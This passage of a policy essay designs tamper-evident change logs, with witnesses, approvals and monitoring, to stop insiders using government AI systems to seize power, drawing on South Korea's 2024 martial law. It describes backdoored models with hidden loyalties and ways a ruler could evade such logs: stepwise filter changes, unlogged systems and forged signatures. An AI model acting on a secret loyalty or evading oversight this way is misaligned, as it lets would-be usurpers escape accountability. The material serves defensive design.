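A permanent record could even make a leader more likely to continue a plot that has already begun. With q at 0.3 and the original V and F, going ahead is worth −5, so a leader who has not yet acted won't start. But suppose the leader has already ordered a change that the log recorded, and expects a 50% chance of the full penalty even after backing out. Backing out is then worth −25, so going ahead looks better. Overseers can reduce this danger by questioning small irregularities early, while a person can still explain or undo them with little penalty.

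### Subordinates who expect to be named

The leader usually needs other people to make the change, and they have less to gain. Suppose a technician would receive a reward worth 10 if the plot succeeds and suffer a penalty of 50 if it fails and investigators identify who made the change. With d as the chance of identification, the technician cooperates if

q × 10 > (1 − q) × d × 50

At even odds of success, the expected reward is 5. If the technician can delete the log afterwards and d is only 10%, the expected penalty is 2.5, so the technician is better off cooperating. If outsiders hold copies of the log and d is 90%, the expected penalty is 22.5, so the technician is better off refusing. The technician cooperates once q exceeds a third if the log is erasable, but only once q exceeds about 82% if it is protected.

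These refusals lower the leader's chances. Suppose the plot needs three technicians and has a 70% chance of success if all of them cooperate. If each cooperates independently with probability 0.9, the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9³, or about 51%. If the log lowers that probability to 0.6, the chance drops to 15%, well below the 33% the leader needs to try. But if the change needs only one technician, the chance is still 42% and the leader goes ahead. A log therefore deters the leader more if several people must approve a change, and it loses this effect entirely if the leader or a loyal AI agent can make the change alone.

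In reality technicians watch each other, so one person's refusal or compliance may lead others to do the same. A leader can also promise pardons or threaten to punish refusal. A log entry that names the minister who gave the order may even reassure the technician, who can later claim to have been following orders. The law would have to make clear that obeying a plainly unlawful order is no defence, and that a technician who refuses one is protected.

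None of the experiments measured whether subordinates refuse orders because their names will be recorded in a log. The village heads in Olken's study and the mayors in Brazil were mostly in charge of the spending that the auditors examined.

### Rulers who act in the open

In a scenario described by Forethought, a popular president publicly announces that the government's AI systems must put presidential directives first. A change log would reveal nothing this president wants to hide. Many usurpers prefer to act with the appearance of legal authority. They may cite an emergency power or get a friendly legislature to pass a statute. The log would then contain an accurate, signed entry with a legal basis, which some officials might take as proof that the order was proper.

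The main reply is that acting openly costs a ruler allies. A secret change lets the ruler present everyone with an accomplished fact. An announced one forces ministers, officers and suppliers to decide whether to be associated with it while they can still refuse, and it gives opponents time to organise. (South Korea's president declared martial law openly in December 2024, and the next section examines how much time his opponents had.)

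In the model, the ruler has two routes and takes the better one. Suppose the secret route has a 60% chance of success, the open route has a 25% chance, and the ruler will act only if the chance is at least 33%. A log that closes the secret route then prevents the attempt. If the open route has a 45% chance instead, the ruler takes it, so the log lowers the chance of success from 60% to 45% but does not deter the attempt.

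Exposure deters officials more when other people can still penalize them. In Indonesia, the threat of exposure had the most effect on village heads who would soon face voters. In Brazil, the extra legal action after audits occurred mostly in places with a judicial district. A ruler who has already postponed elections and filled the courts with supporters would risk little by openly changing the government's AI systems.

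## South Korea's martial law of December 2024: whether exposure comes in time

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television and sent soldiers to the parliament, where the opposition had a majority. Parliament and the courts were still independent, and the attempt collapsed in about six hours. AI had no known part in it, but the timing of events is documented with unusual precision, and courts have since examined in detail how officials tried to delete the records.

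### Six hours in Seoul

This was the country's first martial law since 1980, according to CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*. The table's times before midnight come from Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*, and the later ones from ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention*. Other accounts put the declaration a few minutes later, at 10:29 or 10:30.

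| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:23 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law in a televised address |
| 10:40 p.m. | The main opposition party calls an emergency session, and its leader urges legislators to go to the National Assembly |
| 11:00 p.m. | Martial law takes effect |
| Shortly after midnight | The speaker, Woo Won-shik, announces on YouTube that the Assembly will respond |
| About 12:35 a.m. | Woo reaches the main chamber, and soldiers break windows to enter the building |
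| 12:47 a.m. | Woo opens the meeting |
| About 1:00 a.m. | All 190 legislators present vote to lift martial law, and troops and police soon begin to leave |
| 4:30 a.m. | Yoon lifts martial law after a cabinet meeting |

Yoon announced martial law himself, so nobody had to discover the attempt. DW reported that national television showed a military helicopter landing at the Assembly. Thousands of protesters took to the streets. The leader of Yoon's own party joined the call to annul the decree, and 18 of the party's legislators voted to lift it.

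The soldiers and police were also slow. Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), a translation of the Constitutional Court's ruling, describes how Yoon phoned the national police chief six times. The police then sealed off the Assembly, so some legislators climbed over the walls and others never got in. Yoon told the army's special forces that too few legislators had arrived for a vote, and ordered them to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside." The soldiers never reached the chamber. The court concluded that the vote was possible only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

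Some commanders did cooperate. The head of military counterintelligence, Yeo In-hyung, asked the deputy head of the spy agency to help find 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and party leaders. But enough officers held back for long enough that legislators could vote, and the attempt failed.

### The secure phones

Yoon and several senior officials used encrypted phones managed by the Presidential Security Service, the agency that guards the president. The agency also ran the server that logged their calls, so anyone investigating Yoon would need records that his own guards controlled. The server deleted those records automatically every two days.

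On 6 December, three days after the declaration, somebody with access to the server remotely erased information belonging to three users: Yoon, Seoul police chief Kim Bong-sik, and Hong Jang-won, the spy agency's deputy head, whom Yeo had asked for help. The police later compared the erasure to a factory reset. The Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor Indicts Former Security Chief Park Jongjun Without Detention* describes a call at about 4:43 that afternoon in which the security service's chief, Park Jong-joon, discussed Hong's phone with the head of the spy agency. According to the indictment, Park said they had to delete the phone's data to keep the call records from being exposed.

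Yoon also ordered Park's deputy, Kim Seong-hun, to delete records from the secure phones. Choi (2026), in *‘Blocking the Arrest of Yoon Suk-yeol’ Presidential Security Service executives*, reports that the charge over this order concerned the call logs of three military commanders. Nobody deleted those logs on the server. Park had declined to cooperate when Kim asked, according to Financial News' *Former PSS chief Park Jong-jun acquitted in first trial* (2026).

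The police could not carry out a search warrant for the server, so on 23 December they sent the president's office and the security service a letter asking them to preserve the data. Forensic work began only on 30 April 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Police Secure Encrypted Phone Server Records Related to 'Yoon Arrest Prevention'* reports that by 22 May investigators had recovered most of the records that the server had automatically deleted. A week later, the security service had handed over all call records from 1 March 2024 onwards. The analysis also exposed the remote deletions, 171 days after they happened.

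These records survived partly by luck, because the automatic deletion left recoverable traces, and partly because the security service disobeyed the president's order. A copy held by an outside body would have been safer, particularly if a court could have opened it without the security service's cooperation.

After martial law had ended, officials also drafted a proclamation that falsely showed the prime minister and defence minister approving it beforehand. They destroyed the document after the prime minister objected. If the law had required an outside timestamp on every valid proclamation, the backdated one would have lacked it. The same requirement for an AI system's change log would make it difficult for an administrator to add a missing approval a few days late.

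### What the courts decided

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, which suspended his powers, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025. The forensic work on the server began more than three weeks after his removal, so the recovered phone records played no part in stopping or removing him.

They mattered more in the criminal trials. In January 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to five years for obstructing his arrest and several related offences. Financial News' *Former President Yoon Sentenced to 5 Years in Prison in First Trial* (2026) reports that the court counted the order to delete phone records as an offence even though the records survived. An appeals court raised the sentence to seven years, and the Supreme Court upheld it in July, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court upholds 7-year prison term for ex-President Yoon* (2026). Yoon had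 also received a life sentence for insurrection in February, which he was still appealing in July.

In May 2026 a court acquitted Park of destroying evidence. It accepted that deleting accounts had been a security measure, because the media had published an image of Hong's secure phone that showed his user ID. On 14 October the Seoul High Court overturned the acquittal and sentenced Park to one year in prison. According to *'비화폰 증거인멸' 박종준 전 경호처장 2심서 징역 1년...1심 무죄 파기* (이, 2026), the judges found that staff had tested the deletion and told Park that it would erase the data. They also found that the head of the spy agency had supplied the pretext of a security incident by treating it as settled that Hong was missing.

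A good log would have recorded when the accounts disappeared and that Park had approved it. Two courts with far more evidence still reached opposite conclusions about why he approved it. Requiring officials to write down their reason at the time would at least stop them from inventing a better one later, although a court initially believed the reason Park gave.

### A time budget

For exposure to stop a seizure of power, this inequality has to hold:

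t_log + t_notice + t_understand + t_act < T

The first term is the delay before a change appears in the log. The others are the time until someone notices the entry, the time until they understand what it means, and the time they need to stop it. T is how long it takes the usurper to reach the point where courts, legislators and commanders can no longer reverse the takeover.

The table applies this to Korea and to two invented cases.

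| | Korea, 2024 | Overnight takeover of a police AI | Six-month redirection of a tax AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before logging | None | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Time to notice | Almost none | 5 minutes | 7 days |
| Time to understand | 17 minutes | 45 minutes | 83 days |
| Time to act | 2 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours | 60 days |
| Total | 2 hours 37 minutes | 2 hours 51 minutes | 150 days |
| Time the usurper needs | Unknown | 6 hours | 180 days |

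In the Korean column, the understanding stage ends at 10:40 p.m., when the opposition called legislators to the Assembly, and the action stage ends with the vote. Nobody knows how long Yoon would have needed, but the margin was thin. If the soldiers had cleared the chamber at 12:45 a.m., they would have prevented the vote, which took place 15 minutes later. The legislators gained time at the start because of television and at the end because the soldiers were reluctant.

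Suppose an AI system assigns most of a country's police patrols. At 1 a.m. an administrator gives command of the system to the president's private office, which would let loyal units surround parliament and the main broadcasters by 7 a.m. An automatic alarm wakes an official, who needs 45 minutes to establish that nobody authorised the change. A judge and a technician take another two hours to reverse it, leaving about three hours to spare.

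A tamper-evident log fails if its alarms go to an inbox that no one opens until 9 a.m., two hours after the takeover is complete. A publication delay of up to 24 hours, which many certificate logs have, could by itself use up all the time available to respond. An insider can also choose the worst moment, such as the night before a public holiday, so overseers should measure their response times at those moments rather than on an ordinary workday.

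A slow scheme poses a different problem because each change can have an innocent explanation. Suppose an administrator turns a tax authority's audit system against the opposition through small changes made two weeks apart, and the pattern becomes recognisable only with the sixth, on day 70. Reviewers who check the log weekly see that change by day 77, and investigators need another 13 days to be confident. If a court then takes 60 days, it stops the scheme by day 150, a month before the opposition runs out of money.

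Instant logging hardly matters here, because it saves hours in a process that takes months. The court's speed matters a great deal. Hong notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that Korea's Constitutional Court took 111 days to decide Yoon's impeachment, and a court that slow would finish on day 201. The wait was tolerable in Korea because Yoon's powers were already suspended. Overseers of an AI system would similarly benefit from a power to restore the previous settings at once and let a court decide afterwards whether the change was proper.

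Yoon's own preparations show how long it can take to understand what an action was for. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports on his conviction over secret drone flights to Pyongyang around October 2024. Prosecutors charged him in November 2025, about 13 months after the flights, alleging that he had ordered them to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Some people in the chain of command knew about the flights at the time but did not necessarily know their purpose.

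### What each officer expects the others to do

How much time there is to act depends on how other people respond. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied this in *Seizing Power* (2014), using data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and long interviews with participants in Ghana. Singh argues that a coup is mainly a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid fighting other soldiers or ending up on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do, and the side that everyone expects to win usually wins.

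A calculation with invented numbers shows why expectations can outweigh loyalty. Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 10 and being on the losing side at −50, and would get an extra 5 from defending the constitution. If p is the officer's estimate of the plot's chance of success, joining is worth

10p − 50(1 − p)

and resisting is worth

10(1 − p) − 50p + 5

Joining becomes the better choice once p exceeds about 54%, compared with 50% for an officer who cared nothing for the constitution. In this example, loyalty to the constitution raises the threshold by only about four percentage points, while a convincing broadcast could change p by much more.

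Plotters therefore try to make their victory look like an accomplished fact. Seizing a radio station helps because every officer who hears the announcement knows that the others have heard it too. This is *common knowledge*, and it is stronger than each person knowing something privately. (The deterrence model in the previous section treated the chance of success as given, but here it depends partly on what people believe about it.)

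Yoon broadcast first, but within 17 minutes the opposition was publicly organising a vote, and soon afterwards so was his own party's leader. Officers and soldiers had good reason to doubt that the matter was settled, and they could obey slowly while they waited to see what would happen. This fits Singh's argument, although some may have held back simply because they thought the orders were wrong.

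A public alarm from a change log could help either the president or his opponents. If an auditor announced at 1:10 a.m. that the president's office had taken control of the police AI, a commander might conclude that the president had won. If the announcement added that a judge had suspended the change and that the speaker of parliament had told police to ignore the system's orders, the commander would have reason to think that resistance was already under way.

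The alarm should also reach everyone at once. If an auditor privately warns 20 commanders, each knows about the change but not whether the other 19 know, so each may wait. A simultaneous broadcast avoids this and also competes with the plotters' own messages. In Forethought's scenario of a hijacked military advice system, the plotters would be telling the whole army that they had already won.

Waiting to raise the alarm until a response is ready makes the alarm more convincing but uses up time. If the overseers can reverse the change within minutes, they should probably do that first, then announce the change and its reversal together. If they can't, the plotters' version goes unanswered while they stay silent. The Korean opposition summoned legislators before it knew whether enough of them could get into the building.

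### False alarms

Most alarms will be false, because improper changes of this kind are very rare. Suppose an AI system has 1,500 administrative changes a year and a monitor wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones, or about 30 a year. If the yearly chance of an attempted takeover is 1 in 200 and the monitor would catch 90% of attempts, about one alarm in 6,700 would be real.

A second check by independent reviewers helps. If they dismiss 99% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, the public hears a false alarm about once every three years, but still only about one public alarm in 68 is real. The public would be right to be sceptical, and after two or three false alarms commanders might ignore a real one.

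The first response should therefore be low-risk and easy to undo. Restoring the previous system prompt for a few hours does little harm if the new one turns out to be legitimate. Calling crowds to parliament is much more disruptive, so overseers should reserve it for cases where the reversal fails or somebody in authority blocks it.

Plotters can also use a false alarm as an excuse. Yoon defended martial law partly by citing suspicions of election fraud, and he ordered soldiers into the National Election Commission to inspect its computers. The Constitutional Court replied that suspicions alone do not amount to a national crisis. It noted that the commission had provided 24-hour camera footage of stored ballots and introduced manual checks during counting.

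A president could similarly claim that foreign hackers had altered a government AI system, then take emergency control of it. A tamper-evident log would help outsiders test that claim, as the ballot footage helped them test claims about the election. The log could not fully disprove the claim, because hackers might have made a change that was never logged.

### When AI has replaced the people who would respond

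If AI systems had controlled the Assembly's gates and the forces inside the building in 2024, Yoon might not have needed to call the police chief six times. One change to the systems' instructions could have closed every entrance and sent machines to the chamber, unless the systems refused. But someone with administrative access could already have made them less likely to refuse.

Automation can therefore make a usurper secure sooner, because there are fewer people to persuade. It can also slow the defenders if they depend on the same systems to deliver warnings, verify orders or open doors. In the overnight example, a takeover that needs 6 hours with human police might need only 2 with automated police, and the defenders' response time of 2 hours and 51 minutes would then be too slow.

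Singh's coordination problem also changes with an AI system. An officer who sees others refusing may change sides, but a public announcement may not affect an AI system that follows its new instructions. The alarm can still influence the technicians who maintain the system and the officials who control its power and network connections. If none of them can interrupt the system, even perfect common knowledge may not stop it.

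AI could make the defenders faster too. A model can check every new log entry at any hour and compare it with months of earlier changes, which might shorten the 83 days that understanding took in the tax example. But the people who change the police system must not be able to change the model that monitors it, and the model's warnings need to reach people by a route that the police system does not control.

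## A change log for a government AI system, worked through

Keeping a monitor out of administrators' reach requires both law and engineering. In 2026, several American writers proposed some of the legal measures, and two technical drafts proposed formats for the records.

### What the 2026 proposals would require

Forethought wants US law to require comprehensive logs of how the government uses AI and to classify them as federal records. Software would automatically report suspicious AI behaviour to an outside body, ideally "something like FISA courts or Congressional committees". (The FISA court meets in secret to oversee national-security surveillance.) Forethought would also let national-security whistleblowers go to Congress, and would expand the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. It sees the yearly defence and intelligence bills as a realistic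 way to enact these measures, since Congress has to pass them. The proposed logs would mainly record what AI systems do, so administrative changes need their own entries.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) proposes that Congress approve the riskiest systems one at a time. Congress would name "Protected Use Cases", perhaps including criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and prosecutions, and ban AI from them by default. To use AI there, the president would submit a plan for a specific deployment, listing its guardrails, users, permitted uses and permitted modifications. Congress could amend the plan and pass it as an ordinary law. The law might, for example, allow security fixes but forbid adapting the software to riskier uses. It could also void the approval if any safeguard is broken. Employees who wilfully ran an unapproved system would face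 civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who wilfully helped them.

The list of permitted modifications would be especially useful for a change log. An auditor who sees that an agency has connected a new database may be able to use the list to show that the agency broke the law, rather than only question whether the change was wise. O'Keefe admits that a gridlocked Congress might handle the list badly, and suggests a new technical office with separate staff for the majority and minority parties.

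The executive branch tests the AI models it uses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* objects that officials have little reason to look for a hidden loyalty to themselves. AI companies also depend on the executive for contracts and export licences, so a company might build in what officials prefer before anyone asks. The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator inside the GAO or in a new body that the president does not control. It warns that the access needed to check a model can also be used to shape it. A congressional evaluator would have the same opportunity, so the log should record its access too.

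In their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne concentrate on controls around the model. Several people would have to authorise a new deployment, and someone independent would verify that the deployed model is the authorised one. The log would record who approved the deployment, what testing took place and how the model should behave. Operators would periodically check the model in service against a reference hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. Banerjee and Aarne add that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor, so a reviewer should question an odd phrase in a new prompt even if it looks harmless.

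### Two drafts for the format of the records

Both formats are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Individuals wrote them, and the IETF has not endorsed either. One dates from August 2026 and expires in February 2027. The March 2026 version of the other expired on 2 October.

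*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) describes an append-only register of an organisation's AI systems. Some fields are public, such as the system's purpose and model version. Others appear only as commitments, which the organisation can open for one auditor at a time. Revisions, evaluations, incidents and suspensions get their own entries. The register has no required field for the system prompt or the filters, though organisations may add fields.

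Reilly's most useful idea is that the organisation should sign a statement about the register's completeness at least every three months. The statement should cover which departments and purchases the register includes, how the organisation looked for unregistered systems and what gaps it knows about. This gives auditors a definite claim to check against network traffic, staff accounts and spending on AI vendors, though the statement will not itself find a missing system.

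*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) describes signed records of the training data, the weights, any compressed version of the weights, the deployment and each answer. Every record after the first contains a hash of an earlier one, so someone who was refused a benefit could in principle trace the decision back to the model's training data. However, the record of an answer has no field for the filters in force, so a model could give validly signed answers under two quite different filters.

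### A benefits-fraud system

The following design is for an invented country whose benefits agency pays eight million people. The agency's AI system reads claims and bank records, gives each claim a fraud score and can suspend payments. A vendor supplies the language model, and the agency writes the system prompt and filters. One filter hides donations, union dues and party subscriptions from the model. Anyone who removed it could cut off payments to the government's opponents while appearing to fight fraud.

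| Field in a log entry | Example | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 2,318, Tuesday 10:40 | Everyone |
| Kind of change | Filter, loosened | Everyone |
| Old and new settings | Show payments to 14 listed charities | Auditors (everyone sees the hashes) |
| Reason | The charities may be fronts for fraud | Auditors |
| Legal basis | The clause that permits this modification | Everyone |
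| Requester | Head of investigations | Everyone sees the role, but the name is sealed |
| Person who gave the order | None above the requester | Everyone sees the role, but the name is sealed |
| Preparer | AI agent 7 | Everyone |
| Human who authorised the agent | Duty engineer, for this filter only, until Monday 17:00 | Everyone sees the role, but the name is sealed |
| Approvers | Director of operations, rights officer | Everyone sees the roles, but the names are sealed |
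| Test results | Effects on 20,000 old claims | Auditors (everyone sees the hash) |
| Expiry | 90 days | Everyone |

The agent signs with its own key and can work only under a signed authorisation from a person. If it passes part of the job to another agent, the second authorisation refers to the first, so the work can always be traced to a person. A broad authorisation such as "clear the fraud backlog" could cover almost anything, so the engineer must also sign the hash of the exact settings the agent produces.

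The field for the person who ordered the change matters when a minister telephones a technician to order one. The technician can name the minister without the minister's consent, and would commit an offence by leaving out a superior's order.

### One filter change from request to loading

The agency's investigators suspect that 14 fake charities are collecting stolen benefits, and they want the model to see payments to them.

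1. On Monday morning the head of investigations files a request with the reason and the legal basis.
2. An engineer authorises an AI agent to write the new filter. The agent adds the 14 names and tests the result on old claims, and the engineer checks and signs it.
3. The director of operations gives the first approval.
4. A rights officer, whom parliament appoints and the agency cannot dismiss, reads the 14 names, makes sure that none is a union or a party, and gives the second approval.
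5. At 10:40 on Tuesday the log software adds the entry and computes a new root.
6. The witnesses check that the new log contains the old one unchanged, and at least seven of the ten sign the root.
7. Because the change loosens a filter, it has to wait 48 hours. A parliamentary committee and its monitoring software receive the entry at once.
8. On Thursday each server hashes the new settings and checks the hash, both approvals, the inclusion proof and the seven signatures. If anything is missing, the server keeps the old settings.

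The wait gives reviewers two days to examine the change before it can do any harm. Corrections that don't loosen any restrictions could load within minutes.

An administrator might try to alter the checking program itself. To guard against this, the servers allow no remote login and issue signed statements about the software they are running, as in Apple's Private Cloud Compute. The treasury's payment computers check these statements, as the iPhone does in Apple's system, and carry out a suspension only if it comes with a signed statement that the server is running logged software and settings. An insider at the agency would therefore need help from a second department.

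The list of witnesses' keys needs protection too, because anyone who could replace it could appoint ten allies as witnesses. A new list takes effect only after seven of the current witnesses have signed it and a month has passed.

### Choosing the witnesses

Each witness needs only a small computer. Under the open specification *tlog cosignature*, a witness's signature confirms only that the log is consistent, so ten honest witnesses would sign a root covering an entry that removed the filter.

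| Witness | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Treasury | The executive |
| National audit office | Parliament as a whole |
| Governing party's technical staff in parliament | The governing party |
| Opposition's technical staff in parliament | The largest opposition party |
| Supreme court's administration | The judges |
| A group of universities | Their own councils |
| Four foreign audit offices | Four other parliaments |

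Up to three witnesses can be offline or refuse to sign without stopping anything. If four refuse, the agency can't load new settings, but the system keeps running on the old ones. A witness that refuses has to publish the failed check, so that others can tell a real inconsistency from a political protest.

The six domestic witnesses can't produce seven signatures alone, even if a ruler coerces all of them. But the four foreign witnesses can block changes if they act together. Any rule that requires at least one foreign signature has this consequence, so the foreign witnesses should come from countries that rarely cooperate against this one. Four refusing witnesses could also block their own replacement, so as a last resort the servers would accept a new list signed by both the speaker of parliament and the supreme court, after a two-thirds vote and 60 days' public notice.

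Witnesses who collude are more dangerous than witnesses who refuse to sign. Any two groups of seven share at least four witnesses, so three corrupt witnesses can't get seven signatures on each of two conflicting versions of the log, but four can. A ruler who controlled all six domestic witnesses could show one foreign witness a log with an illicit change and another a log without it. Both foreign witnesses would sign honestly, giving each version seven signatures. To expose this, every witness publishes each root it signs, and the committee's monitor compares them every few minutes. The six domestic witnesses' signatures on both versions would prove that they had cheated.

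### The emergency path

On a Friday evening, a date error makes the system suspend 40,000 pensions, and the correction can't wait until Tuesday. Two duty officers, one from the agency and one from the rights office, can immediately restore earlier settings or stop all suspensions.

They can choose only from a short list of earlier settings that reviewers still consider safe. (Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 followed an update that brought back old instructions.) The servers accept the change before the witnesses have signed, but the log and the committee receive it immediately. If the usual approvers don't confirm the change within 24 hours, it lapses, and the system can then pay claims but not suspend them.

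The emergency path cannot loosen a filter, add a database or admit a new user, so a usurper could do very little with it. These limits are workable because a benefits system can safely stop for a while. Because an air-defence system can't, its designers would have to give the duty officers more freedom, which someone could abuse.

### Changes that must stay secret

Publishing the list of 14 charities would warn the people behind them, so the public sees only a commitment. But the public has to trust that the secret list contains no political parties. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) studies a similar problem with surveillance in the United States.

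American judges can order a technology company to hand over a customer's data, and they often seal the order so that the suspect does not find out. Many orders stay sealed for good because the courts forget about them. Judge Stephen Smith proposed publishing a cover sheet with basic facts about each sealed order. Frankle and colleagues went further and designed a public append-only ledger:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which the seal ends.
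2. The police or another agency posts a commitment to the request it sends to the company.
3. The agency adds a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order, for example that both name the same email address.
4. The company posts a commitment to the data it supplies and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
5. When the seal ends, anyone can ask the judge to open the first commitment.

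A commitment here is c = H(D || w), where D is the secret text and w is a random 256-bit number. For the third step, let D be the email address. The agency proves that it knows D, w_1 and w_2 such that

c_1 = H(D || w_1) and c_2 = H(D || w_2)

Here c_1 is the judge's commitment to the address and c_2 is the agency's. The public learns that the two addresses are the same, but not what they are. If even linking the request to a particular judge would reveal too much, the agency can prove that its request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders without showing which.

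The ledger also produces joint statistics without any judge revealing an individual figure. Suppose one judge issued 7 orders and another issued 5. Each judge splits their figure into three numbers that add up to it when the hundreds are ignored, and sends one number to each of three courts. The first judge splits 7 into 52, 31 and 24, which sum to 107. The second splits 5 into 10, 80 and 15, which sum to 105. The courts' totals are 62, 111 and 39, which sum to 212, or 12 without the hundreds. No court has learned either judge's figure. The actual design uses the twelve regional appeals courts, and the figures stay secret as long as at least one of them is honest.

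Frankle and colleagues measured the costs on a single computer with 16 processor cores.

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Storing one proof | 287 bytes, plus the commitments |
| Making a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking a match with one known order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |
| Storing the keys for making proofs | About 1 gigabyte |
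| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |

The last figure covers only the appeals courts' share of the work. Harder questions, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders, could take tens of minutes, which is acceptable for a report that appears once or twice a year.

The benefits agency could use the same method to prove that none of the 14 secret names is on the public register of parties and unions. Frankle and colleagues did not test such a proof, but the software they used can in principle handle it. Several agencies could also publish their combined number of secret filter changes.

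Frankle and colleagues' design trusts judges to post every order. If the police and a company agree to post nothing, the ledger will not show this. The design then relies on a judge noticing the gap if the data is later used as evidence in court. A benefits agency and a treasury that conspired could do the same. The ledger was a proof of concept, and MIT CSAIL (2018) quotes Smith's hope that court administrators would embrace it.

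Someone also has to keep the secret text and the random number, since nobody can open a commitment without them. Reilly recommends destroying both to erase personal data while leaving the register intact. In a change log, that would let an insider make an incriminating entry unreadable. The supreme court and the audit office should therefore each hold an encrypted copy, and nobody should be able to destroy either copy without a court order.

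### Testing the design against a ruler

The simplest attack is to order the log switched off. The log publishes a root every ten minutes even when nothing has changed, so the witnesses notice within half an hour. The servers can't load new settings without it, and after 24 hours without a fresh root the treasury stops accepting suspensions. The ruler is left with a system that can pay people but can't punish them. (Fraudsters might attack the log for the same reason, but the agency could recover most of the money later.)

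To get around this, the ruler would have to order the treasury to drop its check as well. Under a law like O'Keefe's, dropping the check would void the system's approval, and everyone who kept the system running would risk prosecution. A compliant parliament could repeal the law quickly, but it would have to do so in public.

A more patient ruler would split the change into harmless-looking steps. The first adds 14 charities, the next widens "charities" to "associations", and a later one lowers the score at which payments stop. To detect this, reviewers keep 5,000 pairs of invented claims that are identical except that one claimant in each pair pays union dues. At first the system suspends both groups equally often, and an alarm goes off if the gap between their suspension rates grows by two percentage points. Suppose each step adds 1.5 points. If reviewers compare each version only with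 the previous one, no step sets off the alarm, and after six steps the gap is nine points. Comparing each version with the original settings would set off the alarm at the second step, when the gap reaches three points. Reviewers also need to keep the test claims secret and replace them regularly, or an insider could design changes that pass.

Retraining the model with a hidden aim is much harder to stop, because every later hash would match. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had the model's weights and training data, so parliament's evaluator needs both. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the weights keep changing during training, so there is no stable hash to check, and that storing every step would take enormous space. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one copy takes 200 gigabytes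 and 100,000 copies take 20 million gigabytes.

The agency should therefore treat retraining as a new deployment that needs parliament's approval, and keep the training data and both the old and new weights. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other's work. The agency could run a second company's model on 1% of claims and have people examine the disagreements. This might reveal a steady bias against union members, but it would probably miss a backdoor triggered by something like the date of an election. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a 2024 experiment with models that wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024.

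Finally, the ruler could leave the logged system alone and use an unlogged one instead. The treasury would reject automatic suspensions from the unlogged system, but that system could still produce a list of names for loyal caseworkers to enter by hand. The treasury therefore counts manual suspensions too, and publishes the weekly total. If caseworkers normally enter 300 a week and suddenly enter 9,000, someone will ask why. A ruler who added only 20 names a week would escape this check, although auditors might still find payments to an AI vendor that the agency's completeness statement left out.

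### Costs, leaks and named staff

Most of the cost is people's time. Suppose the agency makes 600 changes a year, and that 60 of them loosen something and take each of the two approvers two hours. If the other 540 take each approver 15 minutes, the total is 510 hours, about a third of one person's working year. The evaluator and the monitors would cost much more, but many agencies could share them. Approvals also cause delay, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that security measures like these slow developers down so much that companies avoid them. Requiring two approvals for every spelling correction would soon teach people to sign without reading, so trivial changes should need only one.

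Even a log of commitments can help an adversary, because, as Reilly notes, a burst of entries can reveal an incident before anyone announces it. An intelligence agency could hide its activity by putting exactly five commitments under each ten-minute root and filling the unused places with empty ones. Foreign witnesses would then see the same number of hashes during a crisis as at any other time. This adds up to 262,800 commitments a year, or about 8 megabytes. Auditors could open the commitments to confirm that the fillers are empty.

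Reilly would record only the role of the person responsible, so that the register isn't used to monitor employees. That is sensible for an ordinary inventory, but deterrence depends on each technician expecting investigators to find out who made a change. Publishing the names would expose staff to harassment and make them easy targets for foreign spies. After a takeover, the new ruler could also use the log to find every official who had refused an order.

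Sealing signers' names reduces these risks. Frankle and colleagues suggest *group signatures*, which show that a member of a group signed without revealing which one. In a standard group signature, a designated authority can still identify the signer. The agency could split that power among five holders, including the opposition and a foreign court, so that any three, but no fewer, could identify a signer. In a small office, there may still be so few engineers that colleagues can guess who signed.

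### When the cryptography ages

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

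Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national-security systems to speed up the same move. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. If so, many transparency logs have a problem, because they use such curves for signatures. Sharif uses one for every signature in the draft's chain and acknowledges that it would not withstand a quantum computer.

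An attacker who could forge signatures could fake approvals for new changes, or rebuild the whole log with a false history and forge the witnesses' signatures on it. Transparency.dev warns that forgeable witness signatures would make witnesses useless and might let split views go undetected. The attacker still could not alter an old entry without changing the root, because that protection comes from hashes, and nothing in the announcement suggests that SHA-256 is affected. An auditor could therefore expose a rewritten history by checking it against old roots they had kept, but not by relying on the signatures alone.

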